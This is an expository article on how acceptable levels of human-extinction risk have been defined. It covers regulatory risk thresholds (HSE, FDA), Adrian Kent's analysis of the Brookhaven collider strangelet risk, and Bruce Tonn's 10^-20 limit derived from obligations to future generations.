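# Acceptable annual risk of human extinction in 2000s futures studies

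## What an acceptable risk of extinction means

An acceptable risk is a probability of harm at or below which people judge an activity or situation tolerable. Regulators have set such probabilities for nuclear plants, food residues and waste sites. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), Bruce Tonn asked what risk of human extinction is acceptable. He started from three obligations to future generations and arrived at probabilities at or below 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion. Judging a risk in this way, by whether it exceeds a limit set in advance, is called the threshold approach.

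Tonn came to the question from futures studies, an academic field concerned with possible, probable and preferable futures, often explored through scenarios and surveys. Its practitioners usually describe several futures and ask which people should work towards or guard against.

Tonn's paper appeared in *Futures*, a journal of "policy, planning and futures studies" that had already published his work on very long time spans. In *Distant futures and the environment* (2002), he assumed that a catastrophic die-off of other species would also cause human extinction, and argued that people must therefore prevent one. *Futures sustainability* (2007) presented a framework for public policy on the very long term.

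Tonn worked at the University of Tennessee and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee. The laboratory's list of publications includes his article *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, which also concerns ethical obligations. He has worked on other subjects too. Public Health Post's biography *Bruce Tonn* describes him as president of Three3, a non-profit organisation in Knoxville known for research on energy efficiency in low-income homes. He has continued to write about extinction. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025), written with the physician Christopher Tonn, argued that preventing extinction fits the values many clinicians already express in their daily work.

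### Extinction and existential risk

Human extinction is the death of the last human being. Much of the related literature uses a wider term, existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) uses it to cover both extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would count, as would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even with billions of people still alive.

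Existential risk includes extinction risk, so it is always at least as large, and an estimate of one cannot be used as an estimate of the other. A limit on extinction risk does not limit other existential risks, so a society could meet Tonn's limit and still run a high risk of permanent tyranny.

### Annual and cumulative risk

A probability of extinction means little without a stated period. Annual risk is the probability of extinction within one year, and cumulative risk is the probability of extinction over a longer period. If the annual risk is p, the chance of surviving one year is 1 - p. The chance of surviving n years at the same annual risk is (1 - p)^n, so the cumulative risk is 1 - (1 - p)^n.

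If the annual risk of extinction is one in a thousand (10^-3), the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the cumulative risk is about 9.5%. Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answer (here 10%) as long as the result is small. This shortcut fails over long periods because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

| Constant annual risk | Over a century | Over a million years | Over a billion years |
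|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | about 9.5% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 10^-6 | about 0.01% | about 63% | practically certain |
| 10^-20 | about 10^-18 | about 10^-14 | about 10^-11 |

The annual risk of extinction that a writer can accept depends largely on how long a future the writer has in mind. An annual risk of one in a million looks negligible over a century, but over a million years it makes extinction more likely than not. Keeping the cumulative risk over a million years below 1% requires an annual risk below about 10^-8.

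The formula assumes that the risk stays the same every year. Any constant risk above zero makes extinction practically certain over a long enough period, but a falling risk may not. If the annual risk began at 10^-3 and halved every century, the cumulative risk over all future time would be only about 18%. A high risk that people expect to reduce quickly may therefore carry a lower total chance of extinction than a smaller risk that never falls.

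### How regulators limit risks to individuals

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, has explained its risk limits in unusual detail. It published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, after a public inquiry into a planned reactor had asked for guidelines, and revised it in 1992. The HSE distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it, a distinction missing from Tonn's question. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands.

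HSE based its limits on risks people already tolerated. It set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most that any substantial group of workers in British industry ordinarily faced. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, because they had not chosen the hazard. This happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE judged that people do not change their behaviour in response to a risk of around one in a million a year, roughly that of electrocution at home, and called risks at that level broadly acceptable. Between this level and the upper limit, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

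These are risks to an individual. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework beyond nuclear power. It describes how assessors usually estimate the chance of death for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it.

The American figure of one in a million has a different origin and meaning. It began with cancer-causing residues in food. US law forbade any residue of certain animal drugs in meat, but a laboratory can only show that a residue is below the level its instruments can detect. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, a memoir of his years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Joseph Rodricks recalls finding it odd that the sensitivity of the instruments determined what counted as safe. He took up a method that Nathan Mantel and William Bryan had published in 1961. They extrapolated from animal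 experiments to doses too low for their effects to be measured, and called a dose "virtually safe" if it added no more than 1 in 100 million to a lifetime's risk of cancer. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kathryn Kelly (1991) reports that Mantel told her "We just pulled it out of a hat" when she asked where that number had come from.

The FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure in 1973 and relaxed it to one in a million in its final rule of 1977. Rodricks says plainly that this was a policy choice, not a scientific finding. By Kelly's account, the FDA meant the number as a level of "essentially zero" risk, below which it need not look further, and explicitly not as the highest acceptable risk. Other agencies then borrowed the number, and with repetition it came to be treated as that upper limit. Kelly was a consultant arguing against costly clean-ups, so her conclusions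 about waste sites should be treated with some care, but her account of the sequence of events agrees with that of Rodricks, who favoured the method.

The courts also pushed agencies to quantify risk. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit for benzene because the regulator had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* credits this decision with a major push for risk assessment inside the agencies. Travis and Hattemer-Frey (1988) reported in *Determining an acceptable level of risk* that a federal appeals court later ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to identify an acceptable level of risk for airborne carcinogens.

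No single level of acceptable risk emerged. The EPA's rules for hazardous waste sites treat risks from 10^-6 to 10^-4 as generally acceptable, and Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions that found the level applied in practice was closer to 10^-4. US workplace limits for substances such as arsenic and asbestos leave risks of several in a thousand, according to a National Academies table. One in a million is still the customary threshold for a risk too small to bother with. Shrader-Frechette (2024) calls it standard and interprets recent studies that asked people directly about risk as support for it.

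The British and American figures are both one in a million, but they differ by a factor of about 70 when compared over the same period. HSE's figure is a risk of death per year, which adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over a seventy-year life. The FDA's is a risk of cancer over a lifetime, or about 1 in 70 million per year. Applying "one in a million" to extinction therefore requires specifying whether the risk is per year or per lifetime.

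### Where extinction strains the method

A regulator's estimate rests largely on records of failure. In HSE's simplified reactor example, the pumps feeding water to the boilers fail about once in 100 years, judging by similar pumps elsewhere, and the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance that both fail together is then about 1 in 10 million a year, provided that no single cause can disable both. HSE was cautious where records were lacking. It would not assume that safety software failed less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and it admitted that past incidents were too few for a reliable estimate of how often operators badly misread the state of a plant. It also warned that even a finished figure of one in a million should not be taken literally.

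Human extinction has no past record from which to estimate its frequency. Analysts can sometimes estimate the frequency of a contributing event, such as the impact of a large asteroid, but they must still judge whether it would kill everyone. For a new technology, they may not be able to estimate even the frequency. Tonn's limit of 10^-20 is much harder to assess against than existing safety targets. It is thirteen orders of magnitude below the lowest accident frequency that HSE set as a target in its reactor guidance, one in 10 million reactor years. The limit is well defined, but it is far too low for an assessor to show that a real situation meets it.

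Regulators' methods for setting risk limits are also hard to apply to extinction. HSE inferred tolerable levels from the risks people already ran, which is known as the revealed-preference approach. According to the encyclopedia entry *Acceptable Risk*, this approach assumes that society has arrived at a nearly optimal balance of risks and benefits through trial and error. Societies learn from mining disasters and train crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. The main alternative is to ask people what they would tolerate, but only people alive now can answer.

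Extinction also differs from most other risks because everyone dies at once. Suppose that each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-million risk of death this year. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will die and humanity will survive. If all the risk comes from a single event that would kill everybody, there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity ends this year, and otherwise nobody dies. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or neither.

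Regulators face a smaller version of this problem and set further limits for what they call societal risk. In 2001, HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based the figure on a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE cautioned that the criterion might not apply to other kinds of accident, such as a dam burst or a crush in a stadium. Extinction differs far more from an industrial accident than these do, so the criterion is even less likely to apply to it.

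HSE's approach to risk is hardest to apply to extinction because of the generations who would never live. HSE listed the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations among the harms that have no agreed weighting. Its wider justification also depends on the people at risk, who tolerate a hazard because they gain something from it. HSE left the final judgement to them, acting through Parliament and public debate. Later generations would lose their existence and have no part in the decision. Tonn relied on obligations to those generations where regulators rely on the consent of the living.

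### Two questions about the same risk

Writers in these debates often shift between two separate questions: what level of risk is tolerable, and which reduction in risk does the most good for the money and effort available.

HSE's 2001 guidance gives each question its own criterion. An equity-based criterion rests on the claim that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and it usually leads to a limit above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. A utility-based criterion compares what a safety measure achieves with what it costs. HSE objected that fixed limits tend to push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, and that comparing costs and benefits puts no upper bound on the risk a person may have to bear. Its own framework uses limits mainly for the highest risks and compares costs and benefits for lower ones.

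The two criteria can lead to different spending decisions. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and there are two hazards. The first has an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, which a given sum would reduce by 1 in a million. The second has an annual risk of 1 in 200,000, which the same sum would reduce by 4 in a million. A regulator concerned with tolerability would spend the money on the first hazard, because only that one exceeds the limit. Someone who wants the largest reduction in risk would spend it on the second, even though it already meets the limit.

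Nick Beckstead, Peter Singer and Matt Wage address the second question by arguing that people should cut even a small risk of extinction if they can do so at an acceptable cost. Their example is a reactor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of meltdown, which no sane person would ignore. The example does not isolate the second question, because such a reactor would fail on the first as well. Even if the 1 in 1,000 covered forty years of operation, the annual risk would be about 1 in 40,000, and HSE put the chance of a large release from a modern plant well below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two questions can have different answers only for a risk that is already under the limit. The threshold approach gives no reason to reduce such a risk further, whereas Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, holds that even relatively small reductions in existential risk can have enormous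 expected value (the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability).

A limit on acceptable risk does not determine what to do when a risk exceeds it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) observed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. If every available course of action carries a risk of extinction above 10^-20, all of them are unacceptable, and the limit provides no way to rank them. Tonn and Stiefel (2014) later addressed this problem in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, where they asked what society ought to do once the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable threshold.

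## Limits derived from existing safety policy: Adrian Kent and the collider debate

The physicist Adrian Kent of the University of Cambridge made the period's fullest attempt outside futures studies to say how small a risk of extinction must be. He wrote *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) in response to a dispute over a particle collider on Long Island. He had circulated a first version in 2000, and *Risk Analysis* published the paper in 2004. Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead, a question he thought nobody had seriously examined. He took the safety standards that governments already applied to other hazards and worked out what limit they implied for the risk of an accident that would kill everyone. Tonn later started from obligations to future generations instead.

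### Compton's three in a million

Physicists had faced a similar question in 1942, when Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set off a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, later recalled working through the problem himself and finding such a reaction "incredibly unlikely" (interview in Horgan 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Emil Konopinski and others then made a fuller calculation. Their 1946 report found that the reacting air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion.

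The number came much later, in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account of a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

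Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced such a figure. The physicists' analysis contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had publicly written in the 1970s that ignition was impossible and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. In the interview with Horgan, he added that Compton never saw the calculations.

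Kent still thought Compton had probably made the statement, because Compton could easily have corrected Buck and apparently never did. If so, the figure is useless as an estimate of the risk, but it does indicate that Compton would tolerate roughly a three-in-a-million chance of global catastrophe in a wartime race for a decisive weapon. Even that is doubtful, because Compton says in the same article that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". That is hard to reconcile with accepting any calculated chance of it.

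According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark urged companies to repeat Compton's exercise for highly advanced AI, and put the probability of an existential threat at 90%. PC Gamer reports that he calls the probability of losing control of such a system the "Compton constant". Tegmark's constant is an estimate of risk, while Compton's figure of three in a million was a limit on how much risk was acceptable.

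### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them in *Scientific American* but made matters worse by mentioning, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce "strangelets". He called a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea.

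A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would behave like an exotic atomic nucleus and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract nearby nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had consumed the planet. For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small negative strangelets would have to exist, and the collider would have to make one. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt all three conditions. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that the strangelet would also have to last long enough to start a chain reaction.

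Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Busza, Jaffe and Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) held that theory alone ruled out a dangerous strangelet. It also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for about five billion years, causing some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei, while the collider would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years.

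In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three theorists at the European laboratory CERN, pointed out a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon by a cosmic ray might be travelling so fast that it would break up in the rock, whereas the collider's two equal beams meet head on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets made there would drift into the gas from which stars form and eventually destroy those stars in supernova-like explosions. From the observed rate of supernovae, the theorists calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below 10^-19 per collision. For the 2 × 10^11 collisions over the collider's ten years, this gives a total risk below 2 × 10^-8. The bound weakens to 2 × 10^-6 if a strangelet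 takes much longer to consume a star.

Both groups overstated how reassuring their results were. Dar and colleagues concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. At their own upper bound, however, a run of that length would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of producing at least one. Busza and colleagues described the same bound as 10^8 times lower than safety required, which implied that a collider expected to produce about one dangerous strangelet would be safe. They also saw "a comfortable margin of error" in lunar bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000.

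In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how this last mistake arose. If catastrophe at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain catastrophe, but it is only weak evidence against a small risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving.

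In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) had also looked for ways the evidence from the Moon and stars could mislead. He wrote as a devil's advocate, a role he thought a separate team should take in any such review. He suggested that strangelets might form only when two very heavy nuclei collide, in which case the evidence from the Moon's iron would be irrelevant. They might also last long enough to start a reaction on Earth but decay before they could join a star. These objections would not affect the arguments from theory, but a bound of one in a million is of little use unless the assumptions behind it are at least as certain.

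After Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues revised their report. They tightened the lunar bounds, removed the reassuring descriptions and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They conceded that sufficiently contrived assumptions could invalidate every purely empirical limit, and based their confidence on theory. Kent accepted that the revision corrected the scientific record, but not the public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003. He wanted limits agreed before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and assessments that involved experts with no stake in the result.

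### From a bound to a limit

The supernova and lunar figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. To decide whether a bound is reassuring by itself, Kent asked whether people would go ahead with the experiment if they knew the risk was exactly that large. He then multiplied each bound by the world's population, about six billion at the time, to find the expected number of deaths.

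| Source of the bound | Greatest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron-iron collisions at lower energies (Busza and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-11 | about 0.12 |
| Supernovae, rapid destruction (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Moon, gold-iron collisions at lower energies (Busza and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron-iron collisions at the collider's energy (Busza and colleagues) | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

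Kent's least demanding limit rests on the judgement that one certain death is never negligible. An experiment's risk is therefore negligible only if its expected number of deaths is well below one. With six billion people at risk, the probability of catastrophe must be well below 1.6 × 10^-10. This limit covers the whole experiment; spread evenly over ten years, it is 1.6 × 10^-11 a year.

Kent also assumed that losing N lives is at least N times as bad for society as losing one, and that people are risk-averse, meaning they would rather suffer a known loss than take a gamble with the same average loss. Under these assumptions, a 2 × 10^-8 chance of six billion deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Without risk aversion, the two would be equally bad and the limit would be one expected death. The more risk-averse people are, the further below one expected death the limit must fall.

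Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A 2 × 10^-8 risk of death is about an American's annual risk of being killed by a shark, which gives his view some intuitive appeal, but the comparison considers only one person's danger and ignores how many people would die together. Kent replied by imagining a collider certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. No government would have authorised it, whatever physicists learned from it. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of certain deaths at ten or fewer.

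Kent used expected value to compare a small risk of extinction with ordinary accidents, then used the comparison to set a threshold. His method thus combines two approaches that writers on this subject usually treat as opposed.

### Consistency with radiation policy

Applying the standards that governments set for other hazards gives a stricter limit. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site stay below 10^-5 a year, and that operators keep working to reduce it until it fell below 10^-6. It set a separate limit of 10^-6 a year on the risk from unlikely natural events. These limits applied to the most exposed group, which could number from a few people to a few hundred. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five of them.

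A risk of 10^-6 a year of killing five people means 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's six billion people gives about 8 × 10^-16, which Kent rounded to 10^-15. Because risk aversion again lowers the limit, he concluded that an acceptable risk of catastrophe must be well below 10^-15 a year. The calculation does not count future generations. The supernova bound, 2 × 10^-9 a year, is about two million times too high to meet the 10^-15 limit.

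Kent's result depends heavily on which policy he chose and how he read it. Had he started from the Board's absolute ceiling of 10^-5, he would have reached 10^-14. HSE's criterion for industrial sites, which treats an accident killing 50 people as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year, allows 0.01 expected deaths a year. The same division gives about 1.7 × 10^-12, well over a thousand times looser than 10^-15. More fundamentally, the Board's figures limit the risk to an individual, and Kent turned them into a limit on total expected deaths. Someone who thinks the policy exists to protect each person equally, however many others share the danger, could apply 10^-6 a year to extinction without inconsistency. Almost all of the difference between 10^-6 and 10^-15 comes from counting the people who would die at once.

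### Adding future lives

For his strictest limit, Kent counted the people who would never live if the Earth were destroyed. He assumed a steady population of 10^10, lifespans of a hundred years, and a planet that stays habitable for another billion years. On those assumptions, a hundredth of the population is replaced each year, so the number of future lives is 10^10 × 10^-2 × 10^9, or 10^17, which is ten million times the number alive today. Dividing the previous limit by ten million gives 10^-22 a year, and the acceptable risk must again be well below that.

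Kent called the calculation crude. It assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth, with a quality of life at least as good as today's. It leaves out settlement on other planets, which could make the number of future lives far larger. The result also depends on the other dangers humanity faces. If these amounted to a constant annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, humanity's expected future would last about 10,000 years and contain only 10^12 lives. The limit would then rise to about 10^-17.

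The calculation also gives a future life the same weight as a present one. Kent saw no good reason to value a stranger alive today over a stranger born later, and he thought our lives have value largely because they belong to a continuing human history. He found some support in the Radiological Protection Board's guidelines, which give people at any future time at least as much protection as people today. The guidelines support his view less than they appear to, because they protect people who will exist from being harmed by buried waste, whereas extinction would prevent people from existing.

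Kent acknowledged this difficulty when he asked who loses when possible lives never happen. He thought that both the possible people and the living do, but conceded that either answer raises problems. As another approach, he asked whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, on a planet still fit for life. Anyone who answers yes places a high value on the future, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases. Kent did not know which answer most people would give, but thought that policy should follow the majority.

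Tonn's limit of 10^-20 falls between Kent's two annual figures. Kent had happened to use the same number as an example of a limit people were unlikely to agree on.

### Objections to such strict limits

Several people objected that Kent's limits count the possible harm from a risk but ignore the benefits of taking it. He accepted this in part. A collider advances basic science, and it might lead to a discovery that saves many future lives. The probability of such a discovery may be small, but it need not be small compared with 10^-15. The objection therefore has force against the two annual limits, and counting future lives strengthens it, because future people could benefit from discoveries as well as be lost in a catastrophe. It has less force against the comparison with 120 certain deaths, since people who would refuse to let the collider kill 120 have already taken its benefits into account.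 Kent also insisted that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the collider's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible.

Others called the limits utopian and feared that they would halt the experiments and much other human activity. Kent answered that regulators already widely use limits of 10^-6, and that nobody had shown why the risk from a particular mechanism could not be made many orders of magnitude smaller. At Brookhaven, more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on the risk. He was prepared to accept that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. If the policy proved impossible to apply consistently, people would have to reconsider it, but he thought it premature to worry until someone produced specific examples.

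Kent's limits suit a single avoidable project much better than they suit the risks he discusses at the end of his paper, catastrophic climate change and the collapse of the global ecosystem. These dangers come from ordinary economic life, and no one could plausibly put their annual probability below 10^-15. Physicists can postpone an experiment, but a society cannot suspend its agriculture and energy supply while it looks for a better bound on the risk. It is also unclear whether anyone could verify so small a probability.

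A third group of critics denied that survival should take precedence over everything else. Individuals accept danger for pleasure or adventure, they argued, and perhaps humanity should do the same instead of fretting over minute risks. Kent called this arguable, but replied that public policy counts lives because people value life more widely and more strongly than most other things. Basing decisions about extinction on another value would require agreement on which one, and he saw none.

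### The asteroid test

The remaining objection is that people already live with natural risks of extinction, so perhaps they may tolerate a new one if it is smaller. The largest natural risk that Kent thought anyone could estimate reasonably well was the impact of a large asteroid. An asteroid ten kilometres across strikes the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the annual risk of an impact is about 10^-8. Because some people might survive, he put the resulting risk of human extinction between 10^-9 and 10^-8 a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10^-9 a year, or far below that in a more cautious version.

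Officials and scientists at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed the test as a possible defence of the collider. The test is a million times more lenient than the limit Kent derived from radiation policy. The supernova bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year still narrowly fails it, but the most favourable lunar bound passes easily.

Kent thought that a natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years anyway. The asteroid risk is also not fixed, since people can look for dangerous asteroids and may be able to deflect them. He admitted that many thoughtful people found it reasonable to judge an added risk by comparing it with natural ones. He claimed only that there was no consensus on this test, so it could not justify imposing a risk on everyone.

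His reply fits awkwardly with his use of safety policy. HSE, for example, had set its limits for individuals partly by comparison with risks that people already ran, such as accidents at work. Those comparisons have a justification that the asteroid test lacks, because people accept dangerous jobs in return for wages and could choose to make them safer. Nobody gets anything in return for the risk of an asteroid, so the fact that people live with it is poor evidence that they find it acceptable.

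## Tonn's limits from three obligations to future generations

Tonn asked how low the risk of extinction must be for living people to meet their obligations to future generations, whereas Kent worked from existing safety policy. Tonn's 2009 paper names three obligations. The Fairness Criterion concerns the fair treatment of later generations in the risks they bear, the Unfinished Business Criterion concerns what humanity has still to accomplish, and the Maintaining Options Criterion requires the living to keep choices open for later generations. Tonn described all three as qualitative but used each to produce a numerical limit, and every limit was 10^-20 or lower.

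Anyone who accepts all three obligations has to meet the strictest of the resulting limits. Tonn's result therefore allows a risk of at most 10^-20, and the actual limit may be lower.

The paper's abstract gives neither the separate results nor their formulas. The calculations below are reconstructions in round numbers. They show what someone would have to assume to reach a limit of this size, but Tonn may have assumed something different.

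### Human survival as a means of saving other life

Tonn's earlier papers gave a reason to prevent human extinction that did not depend on the interests of future people. In *Distant futures and the environment*, Tonn assumed that humans are obliged to keep Earth-life going into the distant future, even after the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Only an intelligent species could do that, and at present only humans might be intelligent enough. He also assumed that if humans died out, evolution would probably not produce another species capable of it, so the survival of all other Earth-life eventually depends on human survival. He applied the resulting principles to environmental policy in the southern Appalachians.

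One difficulty is that human activity causes many of the species losses that Tonn wanted to prevent. Other life might do better if people disappeared and a more careful intelligent species evolved later. In *Futures sustainability*, Tonn addressed this possibility with a thought experiment, and concluded that humans are "earth-life's best bet". It compares three probabilities:

- *h*, the probability that humans avoid extinction and "transcend oblivion";
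- *r*, the probability that new intelligent life would evolve if humans became extinct;
- *s*, the probability that this new species would avoid its own extinction and transcend oblivion, given enough time.

Human extinction would be better for Earth-life only if *r* × *s* is greater than *h*.

The comparison favours humans even if a successor species would be exactly as good at surviving as they are (*s* = *h*), because the successor might never evolve, which makes *r* × *s* smaller than *h*. To justify preferring extinction, the successor would have to be more than 1/*r* times as likely as humanity to survive. If the chance of its evolving is 10%, it must be more than ten times as likely to survive, and if humanity's own chance is above 10%, no successor could meet this condition.

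Tonn's comparison sets no limit on risk, but it affects how much would be lost through extinction. If a successor might take over, extinction reduces the chance that Earth-life survives from *h* to *r* × *s* rather than to zero. With *h* at 10%, *r* at 20% and *s* at 30%, the chance falls to 6%, a loss of four percentage points instead of ten, so a limit based on that loss could be 2.5 times looser. To loosen the limit a thousandfold, *r* × *s* would have to reach 99.9% of *h*. A possible successor therefore makes almost no difference to a limit as strict as 10^-20, unless its prospects are nearly identical to humanity's.

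This reasoning also leaves out any value specific to human beings. A successor could carry Earth-life to another planet, but it could not give later human generations the fair treatment or the choices that the 2009 criteria concern. By 2009, Tonn had moved from an obligation to keep life going towards obligations that can be met only if humanity survives.

### The period that the limit covers

The abstract of the acceptable-risk paper does not specify whether 10^-20 is a risk per year, per generation or over some longer period. Tonn's other work shows a strong interest in long planning periods. His *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations* (2018) cites his articles on 500-year planning (1987) and 1000-year planning (2004), as well as a study of how institutions might look after nuclear and hazardous waste sites over the long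 term (2001).

Two papers close to the acceptable-risk paper use a thousand-year period. In his 2009 article for the *Journal of Cosmology*, Tonn suggested a 1000-year planning horizon for estimating the probabilities of species extinctions and massive losses of human life. Tonn and Stiefel later described the risk of human extinction over the same period. These papers make a thousand-year limit plausible but do not establish one, because analysts can estimate a risk over a thousand years and still compare it with an annual limit.

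If Tonn's limit of 10^-20 is annual, it allows a cumulative risk of about 10^-17 over a thousand years and lies between Kent's two annual limits of 10^-15 and 10^-22. If it covers a thousand years, the equivalent annual limit is 10^-23, which is stricter than both of Kent's. The reconstructions below treat it as annual, which is the more lenient reading.

### Fairness

Fairness between generations usually means that people should not impose risks on their descendants that they would refuse to take themselves. Setting a numerical limit on this basis requires a level of risk that living people accept, which Tonn may have taken from environmental regulation. In the *Journal of Cosmology*, Tonn described an existing framework that covered both human extinction and "premature, involuntary human deaths from environmental risks", the deaths that regulators' limits address. His 2018 paper also cites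 Kelly's history of the one-in-a-million standard and the two main safety studies of the Brookhaven collider, but not Kent's paper. These citations are weak evidence of what Tonn was using when the acceptable-risk paper came out nine years earlier, in 2009.

Britain's safety regulator calls an annual risk of death of one in a million broadly acceptable. If people today accept that risk, the simplest version of fairness gives each later person the same protection during their lifetime. An annual extinction risk of 10^-6 would meet this standard, because extinction would be no more likely to kill someone in the year 3000 than a broadly acceptable hazard is to kill someone today. This limit is a hundred trillion times higher than Tonn's.

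A stricter version also counts the chance that later people never live at all. Someone due to be born in *T* years will never live if humanity dies out first, and at an annual risk *p* the chance of this is about *p* × *T*. Strict equality between generations is then impossible, because any constant annual risk leaves distant generations worse off than near ones. A limit can still cap the risk for the most distant generation considered. If the cap is one in a million and that generation lives a billion years from now, the annual risk must be at most 10^-15. Reaching 10^-20 this way would require looking a hundred trillion years ahead.

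A limit as low as Tonn's is easier to reach by counting every future life. Kent had estimated that the Earth could support about 10^17 future lives. At an annual extinction risk of 10^-20, the expected loss is 10^-3 lives a year, or one life every thousand years. This calculation only checks the size of Tonn's limit, which he derived differently. A limit of 10^-20 is about what one would expect from someone who counts a billion years of future people and accepts an expected loss of almost none of them. Kent's stricter limit, 10^-22, allows about a hundredth of that loss.

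Such a total has a less clear connection to fairness, which ordinarily compares how different people fare. A person who might live in a million years is not treated worse because 10^17 others might also live, just as a passenger on a full train is in no more danger than one on a nearly empty train. Multiplying by the number of lives makes extinction worse in total but does not make anyone's share of the risk less fair. Anyone defending 10^-20 as a requirement of fairness would have to explain why the number of people affected matters. It is also disputed whether people who never come to exist can be treated unfairly.

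### Unfinished business

The second obligation has a longer history in philosophy. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that many human achievements are recent. People began to abolish legally entrenched social and political hierarchies barely 200 years ago, discovered relativity and quantum mechanics about a century ago, and decoded the human genome only about 20 years ago. If humanity died out soon, it would have only just begun such work.

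*Unfinished Business* credits the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who discussed the idea in 1978, with first proposing it. Knutzen finds similar remarks in Tonn's 2009 paper and in earlier essays by the futurists Wendell Bell and Richard Slaughter on why people should care about future generations. Tonn's 2018 paper cites both essays but not Bennett, so Tonn may have met the idea within futures studies, although the references alone cannot show this.

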